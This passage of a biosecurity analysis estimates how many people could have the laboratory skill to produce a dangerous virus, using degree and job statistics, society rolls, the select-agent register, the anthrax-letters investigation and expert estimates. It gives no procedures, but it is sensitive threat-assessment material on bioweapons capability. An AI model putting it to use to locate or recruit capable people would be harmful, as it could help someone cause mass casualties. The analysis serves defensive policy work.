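The remaining difference, between 18.6 million and 12.3 million, has at least two likely causes. The Census Bureau includes people over 64, and it includes immigrants who earned their degrees abroad and so don't appear in a count of American degrees. The cohort method therefore looks reasonable for people who studied in the United States, though it may understate how many graduates live there. The total also depends heavily on which fields count as STEM. An analyst who used the Census total instead of the cohort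 estimate would start with more than three times as many people, and many of the additional people would be nurses.

### From the United States to the world

No country publishes worldwide graduate data as detailed as the American data, so Righetti multiplies the American figure by a single number to estimate the world total. Population alone would give a multiplier of 25, since the United States has about 4% of the world's people, but it has a much larger share of the world's scientists and wealth. Righetti therefore compares several other measures of the American share. The multipliers below are calculated from the study's figures, and some differ slightly from its rounded values.

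| What the multiplier compares | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| STEM graduates in the eleven countries with the most | 11 |
| Scientific researchers | 6.8 |
| Economic output, adjusted for prices | 6.7 |
| Number of universities | 5 |
| Forecasters' views of where biological risk arises | 5 |
| People with high incomes | 4 |
| STEM graduates, excluding China and India | 3.7 |
| Population of high-income countries | 3.6 |
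| Virology doctorates | 3 |
| Universities in the world's top 2,000 | 3 |
| Research spending | 2.2 |

Righetti chooses 3.5 for both groups of graduates and 4 for everyone else. These choices rest largely on wealth, because the study concerns people who could pay for their own equipment. Righetti excludes China and India from the STEM multiplier, which lowers it from 11 to 3.7, because the larger figure ignores wealth. But there is no reason to exclude Chinese and Indian engineers from a count of skilled people, so the multiplier for STEM bachelor's degrees in such a count should be well above 3.5.

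The multiplier for the stock should probably be lower than 11, though, because that figure compares recent classes. Chinese and Indian universities were much smaller thirty years ago, so the two countries have a smaller share of living degree holders than of this year's graduates. A good multiplier would require a separate number of effective cohorts for each large country.

China's growth also affects the estimate for doctorates. According to IT之家's *2025 年我国毕业博士生首次突破 10 万人，今年上半年新招收博士后 1.3 万人* (2026), a Chinese technology press report on a government briefing, more than 100,000 people completed doctorates in China in 2025, for the first time. American universities awarded 58,131 in 2024, and multiplying this by 3.5 gives a world total of about 203,000. China and the United States would then account for about 158,000, leaving 45,000 for Europe, India, Japan and everywhere else, which is surely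 too few. These figures cover all subjects, and biology may differ. Esvelt put the American share of virology doctorates at a third, which supports a multiplier of 3. But unless virology is growing much more slowly in China than other subjects, that multiplier will rise as recent Chinese graduating classes replace older, smaller ones.

### People counted twice

A student who earns a doctorate in the United States and then returns to China is counted twice if the multiplier also covers everyone living in China. Righetti estimates that this inflates the count very little. About 27% of American biology doctorates go to foreign students, and more than 70% of foreign doctoral graduates are still in the United States ten years later, so at most 8% of all biology doctoral graduates would have left. Foreign students earn 8% of STEM bachelor's degrees, and even if 93% of them leave, the count falls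 by only about 7%. Righetti reduces the counts for both groups by 1–10%.

The share of foreign students varies by field, which could matter if an analyst used a broader group. Across all subjects, NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status* shows that 19,371 of the 58,131 doctorate recipients in 2024 held temporary visas. In science and engineering, temporary visa holders were 38% of those who reported their citizenship, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026). If 30% of these visa holders leave, the possible double count in science and engineering is about 11%.

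Whether to discount the American count for graduates who leave depends on the multiplier. Suppose American universities award 100 doctorates, ten of them to students who go home, and universities elsewhere award 200. A multiplier of 3, based on the American share of degrees awarded, gives 300 and counts every graduate once, wherever they live now. A multiplier of 4, based on a quarter of the world's high earners living in the United States, applies to residents, so starting from 100 graduates instead of the 90 who stayed overstates the total by 11%. Leaving out immigrants with foreign degrees has the opposite effect. Since Righetti's 3.5 blends both kinds of comparison, the right discount is unclear, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in the multiplier.

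People with several degrees cause a similar problem. Nearly everyone with a biology doctorate also has a bachelor's degree, usually in a STEM subject, and so belongs to two of Righetti's groups. Removing the 150,000 people with biology doctorates from the 20 million STEM graduates would shrink the larger group by less than 1%. The group called "everyone else" also includes the STEM graduates, because Righetti's appendix gets its figure of 4 million Americans per class by dividing the entire working-age population into yearly classes. At a skill share of 0.1%, counting the 20 million graduates again adds about 20,000 capable people to a total of 430,000. Someone who earned two bachelor's degrees in different years also appears twice in a count of awards, and degree tables don't show how often that happens.

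### Recalculating the totals

The inputs in Righetti's main table multiply out as follows:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans in each yearly class | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could afford the equipment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World multiplier | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 22.8 million | 192 million |
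| Righetti's final figure | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

After rounding, the products for the two larger groups match their final figures, but the product for doctorates does not. It is 87,000, or 101,000 with the appendix's 3,000 doctorates a year, and Righetti rounds the result to about 100,000. Righetti then raises it to 150,000 after a comparison with private sources, including work by a biosecurity consulting firm that used, among other data, the number of journal articles from different countries. The details are not public, so readers can't judge whether the 50% increase was justified. The increase makes little difference to Righetti's overall result, since 50,000 more people at a skill share of 20% add 10,000 to the 430,000, but it would matter a great deal in an estimate limited to trained specialists.

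The third row is the wealth filter. Righetti assumes that the equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000 and uses American wealth surveys to estimate how many people could pay for it. About 75% of people have more than the lower amount and about 50% have more than the higher one, and Righetti starts from 60%. Graduates tend to be richer, which alone would raise the 60% to 70%. The people in these groups are also relatively young, as terrorists tend to be, and adjusting for age alone would lower the 60% to 45%.

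The appendix combines these adjustments into 53% for both groups of graduates and 45% for everyone else, but the main table uses 60% and 30%. The difference is minor for graduates, but using 45% for everyone else would raise the product from 192 million to 288 million. The study's inconsistent figures for household savings therefore change the size of its largest group by 96 million people, without any difference in skill.

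An analyst who wants only the number of people with a relevant doctorate should drop the wealth filter and use 29 effective cohorts instead of 16. The table below applies this method to the 2024 survey data, keeping the multiplier of 3.5 and assuming that every field grew at the same rate.

| Fields counted | US doctorates in 2024 | US stock | World stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 91 | 2,600 | 9,000 |
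| Microbiology and immunology | 1,092 | 32,000 | 111,000 |
| Righetti's two broad groups | 2,607 | 76,000 | 265,000 |
| Nearest match to the fourteen older fields | 4,150 | 120,000 | 421,000 |

The largest figure is about 46 times the smallest. By comparison, Righetti's range for skill loss changes the number of effective cohorts by a factor of two, and raising the world multiplier from 3 to 5 increases the total by two-thirds. The number of capable people could differ by much less than 46 times if the analyst chose a skill share to suit each list, since a narrow list should contain a larger share of people with bench skill. Applying Righetti's 20% to both lists would give 1,800 capable people among the virologists and 84,000 on the broadest list.

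## Counting people in laboratory jobs

A degree doesn't show whether someone has worked in a laboratory since graduating. Employment statistics count people who do laboratory work now, so an analyst doesn't have to guess how much skill they have lost since their degree. These statistics also include technicians, most of whom are missing from counts of doctorates. But they leave out people who have the skill and work in other jobs.

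### The American employment survey

The main American source is a survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor. *Occupational Employment and Wages* (BLS, 2026) gives the latest results, for May 2025. They come from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces, contacted over three years, out of a total of 8.7 million (BLS, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*). Employers report their staff by job, and each job goes under one of about 830 occupation codes. About two-thirds of the sampled workplaces respond, and the BLS fills the gaps with data from similar workplaces.

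The survey covers only employees, leaving out self-employed people such as freelance microbiologists, partners in unincorporated firms, most of farming and all specifically military occupations. It also counts jobs rather than people. It takes each workplace's total staff from unemployment insurance records, and someone on two payrolls appears in those records twice, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods*.

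These figures cover the four most relevant groups. The duties and typical qualifications come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Microbiologists*, a careers guide that also covers similar occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Typical entry degree | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | Bachelor's | Grow and maintain cultures of microorganisms, and identify those found in samples |
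| Biological technicians | 69,620 | Bachelor's | Set up laboratory work for scientists, collect data and make observations |
| Medical scientists | 172,340 | Doctorate | Conduct research on human health, which may or may not involve experiments |
| Clinical laboratory staff | 332,940 | Bachelor's | Run medical tests for diagnosis, treatment and prevention |

Another 33,830 people work as biochemists or biophysicists, and 55,850 are biological scientists whose speciality has no code of its own.

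Estimates for a small occupation vary from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 21,540 microbiologists in May 2023, with a standard error of 3.1%, so the true number was probably between 20,200 and 22,900. The 2025 figure is 12% lower. If its error is similar, the fall is larger than chance would usually produce, but it could reflect changes in how employers describe jobs. The careers guide gives 20,700 for 2024, from a separate series that includes self-employed people. The highest of the three figures is only 14% above the lowest, a small difference compared with the 46-fold range from choosing different doctorate fields.

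### Where technicians fit

Whether people are counted by degree or by job can matter a lot for technicians. Biological technicians outnumber microbiologists by more than three to one, and many presumably spend most of the working day on laboratory tasks. But because they typically have a bachelor's degree, most fall into Righetti's broad group of STEM bachelor's graduates.

About 700 of the 69,620 technicians would be capable at that group's skill share of 1%, and about 14,000 at the 20% used for laboratory biology PhDs. The right figure is probably in between, since technicians have plenty of practice but often in a narrow set of procedures that someone else designed. An analyst with job statistics can at least treat technicians as a separate group with their own skill share.

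### Who is wrongly included

Clinical laboratory staff are the largest group in the table and the hardest to classify. They handle biological samples every day, so they have more bench skill than most science graduates. But hospital laboratories mainly run standard tests, and someone who has performed thousands of blood tests may never have designed an experiment or worked out why one failed. Including clinical staff nearly doubles the total, from about 351,000 jobs for research occupations and biological technicians to about 684,000.

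The title "microbiologist" also covers routine work. About 15% of microbiologists work in pharmaceutical manufacturing and 8% in testing laboratories, where much of the work is probably quality control, such as checking products for contamination. Judging by pay, testing jobs seem quite different from research jobs. The median microbiologist in a testing laboratory earned $55,100 in 2024, compared with $101,740 in research and development.

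Supervisors are another source of overcounting. The Standard Occupational Classification, the federal system of occupation codes, gives supervisors in science and health occupations the same code as the people they supervise, because they usually have similar experience and do similar work (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *SOC Responses*). A senior microbiologist who has not worked with cultures in ten years may therefore still count as a microbiologist.

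The survey lists people who mainly plan and direct resources under management instead of laboratory occupations. It includes 108,690 natural sciences managers across all the sciences. Some are former microbiologists, and a count of laboratory occupations misses them even if they could still do the work.

### Students, postdocs and professors

Universities do much of the relevant research, but their researchers are hard to find in job statistics. When a job fits two occupations, the classification rules favour the one that needs more skill, or the one that takes more time if the skill is equal. A professor who mostly does research could therefore count as a scientist. But the form that the Bureau of Labor Statistics sends to colleges asks for each professor's subject or department and gives a biology professor as an example. Most of them are therefore probably counted among the 50,190 university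 teachers of biological science, a code that covers both the head of a virology laboratory and a lecturer who only teaches.

Postdocs, who are researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate, may already be in the headcount. The classification's general rules do not mention postdocs but place trainees in the occupation they are training for, so a university should report a biology postdoc as a biological or medical scientist. Some universities might instead report postdocs as teaching staff or fellows, so it would be risky to add all postdocs to the total or to assume that they are all included.

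Graduate students are the group most likely to be missing from the survey. Many states do not require unemployment insurance for students who work for their own university; the compliance publisher J. J. Keller lists Louisiana as one. Since the survey uses insurance records to determine the size of each workplace, it probably misses many of these students. It does count 164,090 university teaching assistants, but it does not separate them by subject. Students with a fellowship and no job would not appear.

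A separate federal survey of college staff asks about graduate assistants directly, but it does not solve the problem. The University System of Georgia's *Issues with the Graduate Assistants IPEDS HR Survey Report* shows that the system assigned both laboratory and research assistants to "Computer, Engineering, and Science Occupations", so a biology student and a computer science student would fall in the same category. Enrolment figures are a better source for students than any job count. Sharkey, one of the two experts whose estimates Olvera reports, counted about 60,000 doctoral students in the biological and biomedical sciences and left out some 45,000 master's students because many of their programmes involve no bench work.

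### How many graduates work in their field

The National Survey of College Graduates asks people about both their degree and their job, so it can show how often the two match. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) uses the 2023 survey, which covers people aged 25 to 75, and a census survey of the whole workforce. The size of the American science workforce depends heavily on the definition:

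| Definition | People in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Workers in any STEM occupation, with or without a degree | 36 million |
| People whose highest degree is in science or engineering | 20.6 million |
| Those of them who have a job | 16.2 million |
| Graduates who work in science and engineering occupations | 8 million |

The 36 million include nurses, carpenters and electricians. The other three rows use a narrower definition of science and engineering that still includes the social sciences.

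About 26% of the 8 million graduates in science and engineering occupations have their highest degree in a field outside science and engineering. The other 5.9 million have their highest degree in science or engineering, and they make up 37% of the 16.2 million workers with such a degree. By a similar calculation, another 2.9 million of those workers are in related occupations such as health care. The remaining 7.4 million, nearly half, work in other occupations.

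Life science graduates probably stay in their field less often than that. About 3.25 million Americans have their highest degree in the biological, agricultural or environmental life sciences. The employment survey includes about 1.05 million jobs for life and environmental scientists, life science professors, biological technicians, clinical laboratory staff and natural sciences managers combined. Even if life science graduates held every one of these jobs, two-thirds of them would be doing something else or not working. If 79% of them are employed, the rate for all science and engineering graduates, about six in ten of those employed work outside these occupations. This is a rough limit, because it ignores self-employed people and counts school biology teachers as outside the field.

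A third definition avoids that last problem by counting every job that requires scientific expertise, whatever its title. It would include the biology teacher, a patent examiner with a doctorate in virology and a manager who oversees drug research. The total for science and engineering would probably be well above 8 million. But people with scientific expertise don't necessarily have bench skills, and the patent examiner may not have done an experiment for twenty years.

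The choice of definition greatly affects the count in other countries too. According to DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* (2026), science and engineering professionals make up 3.7% of employment in OECD countries, while research and development workers make up almost 1.6%. An analyst who scales American figures to the world has to use the same definition for the American and global figures.

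### Two estimates of American bench biologists

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many people currently do laboratory biology in the United States, and tries both methods.

The degree method starts with the 3.25 million life science graduates. Of all 20.6 million people with science and engineering degrees, 5.9 million, or 29%, work in science and engineering occupations. Applying 29% to the life science graduates gives about 940,000 people in those occupations.

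The job method counts microbiologists, biochemists and biophysicists, medical scientists, other biological scientists and biological technicians, for a total of about 351,000 people.

| | People |
|---|---|
| **Estimate from degrees** | **940,000** |
| Environmental, agricultural, wildlife and conservation scientists | −176,000 |
| Life science professors | −61,000 |
| Epidemiologists and unclassified life scientists | −20,000 |
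| People with no matching job in the life sciences | −402,000 |
| Scientists in the four laboratory occupations | 281,000 |
| Biological technicians | +70,000 |
| **Estimate from jobs** | **351,000** |

Technicians are added because the National Science Board seems to class them as "related" workers, outside science and engineering. The subtractions are based on the generous assumption that life science graduates hold all the jobs in those rows.

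The 402,000 people with no matching job are the largest part of the gap. Some life science graduates work as programmers, chemists or statisticians, and some are self-employed. But most of the 402,000 are probably an overcount, because the 29% is an average over all fields and is too high for biology. Even if life science graduates held every job for life scientists, environmental scientists and life science professors, only about 17% of the graduates would be in such work.

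The job method is therefore the better starting point, but people at universities have to be added. Adding 50,000 biology professors and Sharkey's 60,000 doctoral students brings the total to about 461,000. This is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because some students may already be in the job figures and many of the professors and medical scientists never do bench work.

The two experts in Olvera started from different headcounts. Sharkey counted only people at universities, about 40,000 life science faculty and the 60,000 doctoral students. Montague started from 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and PhD holders working in industry. Olvera gives no breakdown of that range, but the job figures come close to both ends. The five laboratory occupations plus biology professors add up to 401,000, and adding clinical laboratory staff brings the total to 734,000. Montague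 may not have built the range this way, but including or excluding clinical laboratory staff is enough to produce nearly all of it.

At the doctoral level, by contrast, there are more jobs than graduates. The broadest list of laboratory fields in the doctorate survey gave about 120,000 living American graduates. There are about 206,000 jobs for medical scientists, biochemists and biophysicists, excluding professors, and these occupations typically require a doctoral or professional degree. Physicians who do research, immigrants with foreign doctorates and people with doctorates in fields outside the list fill some of these jobs. An analyst who used only the doctorate figures would probably underestimate how many highly trained biologists work in the United States.

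### Surplus scientists as a warning sign

*Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* (Moodie, Loeb and colleagues, 2008), a paper from the US National Defense University, lists a "mismatch" between trained scientists and available positions among eight possible signs that a state has a secret biological weapons programme. This indicator compares the number of scientists who work for a country's defence establishment with the number that a purely defensive programme would need. The concern is that a state employs far more scientists than its stated purpose can explain. Some analysts might also see a danger in a country training more biologists than it has laboratory jobs for, but the indicator does not count unemployed graduates.

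Moodie and colleagues give the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that posed as a state pharmaceutical business while it developed biological weapons. By the early 1990s, the programme involved an estimated 60,000 people. Occupational statistics would not have revealed it, because an accurate survey of job titles would have found microbiologists and technicians at what looked like a drug manufacturer. The indicator depends on knowing what the organisation needs its staff for, which usually takes intelligence work. Moodie and colleagues present it as a reason to look more closely at a country, not as proof.

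Scientists without a laboratory post are a separate concern, and job data cannot show them either. Employer surveys cover only filled jobs, so they omit unemployed microbiologists and count those who changed careers under their new occupations. Surveys of graduates include both groups, but there are far too many such people for their number to serve as a warning sign. On the figures above, at least 2.2 million American life science graduates are outside the field's main occupations. Most presumably retired, moved into management or found work they preferred.

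Moodie and colleagues worry about a much smaller group, unemployed scientists who once worked in the Soviet and South African weapons programmes. The paper describes cases in which such scientists moved to countries under suspicion or tried to sell their knowledge, and says that Iran reportedly hired several from former Soviet institutes. Some of them had practical experience of weapons work, so even a few could matter more than thousands of people with biology degrees. But the South African programme ended in 1993 and the Soviet one at about the same time. Someone who was 30 in 1992 is now about 64, the upper limit of working age in Righetti's calculation, so nearly all of this group would now be too old to be included in a count of working-age people.

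## Checking the count against membership rolls, access registers and published authors

Degree and job statistics give totals without names, but some other sources list individuals: the members of a scientific society, the people with permission to work with dangerous pathogens, and people who have published papers using a particular technique. Each list leaves out many people with bench skill, but it can still show that a count from degrees or jobs is far too low. Anyone who can match the names on two lists can also estimate how many people are on neither.

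### Members of a microbiology society

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the largest membership society in the life sciences, currently reports 38,000 members in 168 countries. dkNET's directory entry *American Society for Microbiology* lists 39,000 members, more than a third of whom live outside the United States. If that share still holds, at most about 25,000 of ASM's current members live in the United States.

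This number looks plausible for a group of specialists because it falls between the 18,940 people employed as microbiologists and the roughly 32,000 working-age holders of American doctorates in microbiology or immunology. But ASM's members are a different mix of people. Full membership is open to anyone interested in microbiology who has a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in that or a related field. ASM also has a division for educators, and its total probably includes students, since the degree requirement applies only to full members. A member could be a first-year doctoral student, a hospital microbiologist or a lecturer who has not done an experiment in years.

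Many skilled people never join a given society. The benefits, mainly conferences, journals and contacts, matter most to academics. A technician or a company scientist has less reason to pay, and a virologist may prefer a virology society. Members also have to renew every year, and those who don't disappear from the roll but keep their skills. ASM's membership has fallen by 12% since early 2002, when it was about 43,000. American universities award more biology doctorates now than they did in 2014, so the fall in membership probably doesn't reflect a fall in the number of trained biologists.

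The roll is therefore a weak check. Without the wealth filter, Righetti's headcount of laboratory biology PhDs is 250,000 worldwide. A society with 38,000 members, many of them without doctorates, is compatible with that figure and with a figure half as large. The roll could rule out only an estimate smaller than the number of members who hold a relevant doctorate.

### The FBI's appeal to microbiologists

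Investigators used ASM's membership roll in their search for the sender of the anthrax letters. In January 2002, the FBI and the US Postal Service raised the reward to $2.5 million and sent a profile of the sender to residents of New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *Public Urged to Help in Hunt for Anthrax Terrorist* (2002) reports that the profile described someone likely to have a scientific background and perhaps a specific familiarity with anthrax.

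Early that year the FBI also appealed to ASM's members. Bioterrorism Watch's *Was anthrax mailer a bioweapons researcher?* (2002) quotes the message from Van Harp, an assistant director at the FBI's Washington field office: "It is very likely that one or more of you know this individual". Harp thought that one person had probably sent the letters, and that the sender had laboratory experience and the technical knowledge to make a highly refined product. The choice of strain also suggested that the sender had at some time had legitimate access to dangerous pathogens.

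Harp addressed the members as possible witnesses, but the same reasoning made them possible suspects. Schatz reports in *Security Fears Put Scientists Under Scrutiny* that the FBI asked ASM for the names and addresses of its 43,000 members, and that ASM complied. The membership total is the best figure for how many people the appeal addressed, though fewer may have received it.

The roll was a very broad list of suspects. If the share of foreign members was the same then as in the directory entry, more than 14,000 of the 43,000 lived abroad. Abigail Salyers, ASM's president at the time, told Bioterrorism Watch that almost any microbiologist could do the first stage of the work, but that the quality of the finished product pointed to a military laboratory. If she was right, close to 100% of members had the skills for the first stage, but only a very small share had the skills for the whole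 task.

### From a profession to a single flask

The anthrax in the letters was the Ames strain, which gave investigators a much narrower criterion, but they still had to find out who held it. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) explains that the federal government had no systematic record of which laboratories possessed anthrax. The law at the time required laboratories to register only if they transferred such agents.

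The FBI therefore compiled its own list from a government list of registered laboratories, transfer records from 1997 to 2001, inventories from more than 100 high-containment laboratories, interviews with scientists, and publications that mentioned the strain. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) gives the result as 15 American and three foreign laboratories. The National Research Council reports samples from 15 domestic laboratories plus three American facilities that it lists separately, which would make 18 American sites rather than 15.

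The Department of Justice calls the collection of samples comprehensive, but the National Research Council considers that unlikely, because information on transfers was incomplete and nobody could be sure that every laboratory had fully complied. The same gaps could have kept some people with access off the FBI's list.

Investigators then used entry records to identify the people who had worked near the strain. In 2007, genetic tests led them to conclude that the anthrax in the letters came from a single flask at an Army research institute in Maryland. These are the main groups they considered along the way:

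| Group | People |
|---|---|
| ASM members on the roll the FBI requested | 43,000 |
| People under preliminary investigation | 1,040 |
| People under in-depth investigation | More than 400 |
| People with access to the relevant laboratories in two Army buildings after October 1997 | 246–377 |
| People with access to the flask's laboratory in September and October 2001 | 14 |

The groups are not strict subsets of each other, since investigators also looked at people who had never belonged to ASM. The range in the fourth row comes from two access lists, one with 131 people and the other with 246. The Department of Justice warns that some people may be on both, so the total is between 246, if everyone on the shorter list is also on the longer one, and 377, if there is no overlap.

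The Department of Justice concluded that one of the 14, the microbiologist Bruce Ivins, sent the letters. Ivins died before prosecutors brought charges, and the National Research Council found the genetic evidence difficult to assess with formal statistics.

The final group of 14 is about 3,000 times smaller than the ASM roll, mostly because the other 43,000 microbiologists had no access to the flask. Some of them may have had the skill, so 14 is not an estimate of how many people could have done the work.

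One part of the investigation did separate skill from access. A commercial laboratory in the Midwest had received material from the flask, and 42 people had entered the room where it was stored. Investigators judged that fewer than 20 of them, less than half, had the scientific and technical ability to work with the bacterium. The rest were administrators, animal handlers, maintenance workers and quality assurance staff. Working with the bacterium is also easier than making the material in the letters.

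### People with permission to handle dangerous pathogens

American laboratories must now register with the Federal Select Agent Program if they possess certain pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, even if they never transfer them. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with these agents at 230 registered institutions, according to the program's report for that year. This is the newest report in *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, a list from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

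The register lists people by name, so the program can remove duplicates. Institutions held 9,225 approvals, 323 more than the number of people, because a visiting researcher can have approval at more than one institution. Counting approvals instead of people would overstate the total by about 4%.

Approval gives someone permission but requires no test of whether they can carry out a laboratory procedure. It depends on an electronic records check by the FBI, which looks for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, and it lasts three years. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully and six because of a conviction. If the share from the commercial laboratory, fewer than 20 in 42, applied to the whole register, fewer than about 4,200 people on it could work with the agents by hand. But that share comes from one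 company in 2001, and university laboratories may have fewer support staff.

The register also omits many skilled people, such as virologists who work only with unlisted viruses and so do not need approval. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registration, and their staff kept their experience even if they lost their approval. Some people on the register work only with diseases of crops or livestock, so they have little relevance to a count of people who could attack humans.

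Righetti's inputs imply about 8,300 capable people among American laboratory biology PhDs (2,600 graduates a year, times 16 effective cohorts, times a skill share of 20%). The register has 8,902 people, 7% more. This agreement is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the estimate, because the register includes people without doctorates and people without bench skill, and most laboratory biologists have never needed to be on it. If the true skill share among PhDs were 5% or 40%, the register would still contain 8,902 people.

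The register can set an upper limit of 8,902 on a narrower group, the people in the United States who have both the skill and lawful access to a listed agent.

### People who have published with a technique

A published paper is better evidence of skill than a membership or a permit. If a paper reports that a team used reverse genetics successfully, someone on the team had that skill. An analyst can search for all such papers, collect the authors' names and count the people who probably did the work. Other people will have the skill without having published, so the count is a lower bound.

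Counting every author does not produce a lower bound, though, because author lists often include a statistician, a doctor who supplied samples and the head of the laboratory, who may not have done an experiment for decades. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search finds 400 papers with six authors each. Those 2,400 author places represent 1,500 people, because some wrote several papers. If only two authors per paper did the procedure, and they appear on several papers at the same rate as the others, 500 people have demonstrated the skill, and reporting 1,500 as a minimum would overstate the evidence threefold.

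Some journals print a statement of what each author did, which can help show who did the laboratory work. Without one, the analyst might count only the first author, who in biology has usually done much of that work. This count can still be wrong if a technician or an outside company carried out the procedure. The most cautious method is to leave out papers where an outside company did the work, then find the smallest group of people that includes at least one author of every remaining paper.

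Counting authors by name can undercount researchers who share a name, such as Wei Zhang, and overcount those who changed their name after marriage. The analyst also has to remove authors who have died or are past working age, which is difficult because papers do not give ages.

The largest group missing from a count of published authors is people whose work is not published under their own names. Companies keep much of their research private, and governments classify some of theirs. The count could also easily miss technicians, who may only be thanked in a paper. At the Army institute where Ivins worked, for example, technicians prepared material for other people's experiments. Students who learned a technique but left before their project produced a paper are missed too. Countries where scientists publish less, or publish in journals that the main databases do not cover, will seem to have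 fewer skilled people than they do.

An author count is therefore most useful for testing an estimate that looks too low. If an analyst estimated that 300 people could use a technique and a careful search found 500 who had used it, the estimate would have to rise. Finding only 50 would not show that the estimate was too high.

### Estimating who is on neither list

Two incomplete lists can sometimes reveal the size of the whole group. Ecologists use this method to count animals: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a new catch have marks. For people, the formula is:

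**N = n1 × n2 / m**

Here *n1* and *n2* are the numbers of people on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated size of the whole group.

Suppose 2,000 people have published with a technique, 1,500 are on an access register, and 300 are on both lists. (All the numbers in this example and its variations are invented.) A fifth of the people on the register are therefore authors. If being on the register makes someone neither more nor less likely to be an author, authors also make up a fifth of the whole group, which must then contain 2,000 × 1,500 / 300 = 10,000 people. The two lists together contain 3,200 different names, so 6,800 people are on neither.

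That condition rarely holds, because the same people tend to be on both lists. An active university researcher is more likely than a company technician to have published, and may also be more likely to have permission to work with a listed pathogen. In the next example the true total is again 10,000 people, but 2,000 of them are university researchers, who are six times as likely as the rest to be on each list.

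| Group | True number | Authors | On the register | On both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 2,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 540 | 2,000 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 800 | 600 | 60 | 8,000 |
| All together | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 5,000 |

Both lists are the same length as before, but the overlap has doubled to 600, so the estimate has fallen to 5,000, half the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives the correct total, but only if the analyst knows which group each person belongs to and the lists are independent within each group. This method still misses people who had no chance of being on either list, such as employees of a secretive company that uses no listed pathogens.

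Lists that tend to contain different people cause the opposite error. If one list covered university authors and the other covered company staff, the overlap might be only 100, and the formula would give 30,000. Missed name matches also raise the estimate. If misspellings hid 60 of the original 300 matches, it would rise from 10,000 to 12,500.

People on the register who lack the skill also inflate the estimate. Suppose that half of the 1,500 people on it are administrators and animal handlers who never publish, roughly the proportion at the commercial laboratory in the anthrax case. The 300 matches then come from only 750 skilled people, and the correct calculation is 2,000 × 750 / 300 = 5,000. An analyst who used the full register would get 10,000. Active researchers tend to be on both lists, which lowers the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

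The overlap between real lists is also hard to find. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps names in a secure database and publishes only totals, so outside analysts cannot match the names against ASM's members. With about 25,000 American members in ASM and 8,902 people on the register, an overlap of 2,000 would imply a group of about 111,000, and an overlap of 4,000 about 56,000.

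## Cutting the count to people with the laboratory skill

Headcounts from degrees, jobs and registers include many people who could not produce a virus in a laboratory. Analysts exclude them with *filters*, which are fractions for individual requirements, such as training in a technique. Three experts have done this for viruses, and their estimates range from about 40 people to 30,000. The lowest covers only the United States, but that explains little of the difference, because another US estimate also reaches 30,000.

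Most of the gap between the experts' estimates comes from filters for access, meaning whether someone has the right equipment at work and enough time alone with it. The experts disagree much less about how many people have the skill.

### Two routes from doctorates

In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, testimony to a US House subcommittee in December 2021, Esvelt started with OECD records showing that more than two million people worldwide had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering in the previous thirty years. He assumed that one in twenty had any training in growing mammalian cells, which leaves 100,000 people. He then assumed that one in twenty of those were skilled and practised enough to follow a published procedure for producing a virus, which leaves 5,000.

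Esvelt meant both fractions to be cautious and gave the result as "over 5,000". He said the number of technicians and students with the skill "may be comparable", which would bring the total to about 10,000. In testimony to the US Senate in 2022, which Righetti summarises, Esvelt raised the first fraction to one in ten. Starting from the same two million people, that gives 10,000 doctorate holders.

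Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reached "perhaps 30,000" by a different route:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| US virology doctorates, 125 a year for 20 years | 2,500 |
| Add three times as many scientists in related fields who work with viruses (× 4) | 10,000 |
| The US trains about a third of such scientists (× 3) | 30,000 |

The Senate testimony's wording, "at least four times as many", gives a multiplier of 5 once the virologists themselves are added, and a total of 37,500. Only the Geneva wording produces 30,000. Replacing 125 with the 91 virology doctorates of 2024 lowers the Geneva total to about 21,800.

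The second route doesn't filter for skill, so it counts everyone with a virology doctorate as able to follow the simplest procedures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative made a similar assumption when it described virology PhD graduates as likely to have the expertise for consequential research on high-risk pathogens. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Righetti quotes, objected that there are thousands of virologists but far fewer with these skills, and recalled spending half her PhD trying to produce a working copy of a common cold virus. For laboratory biology PhDs, Righetti uses a skilled share of one in five. Applying that share to the 30,000 would leave 6,000 people, which is close to the 2021 figure.

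The two routes also differ in how they scale American figures up to the world. According to the House testimony, 25 people a day earn one of these doctorates in the United States, or about 9,100 a year. Thirty years at that rate is about 274,000 people, or 14% of the two million, so the first route's world total is about seven times the American one. The second route multiplies the American figure by only 3. If the American share of virology were also 14%, the second route would give about 73,000 people instead of 30,000, but virology may well be more concentrated in the United States than the life sciences as a whole.

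The count also depends on the task. In 2021 Esvelt counted people who could produce most known viruses for which a procedure exists. The 30,000 are people who could follow "the most straightforward" procedures, and more people can do an easier task.

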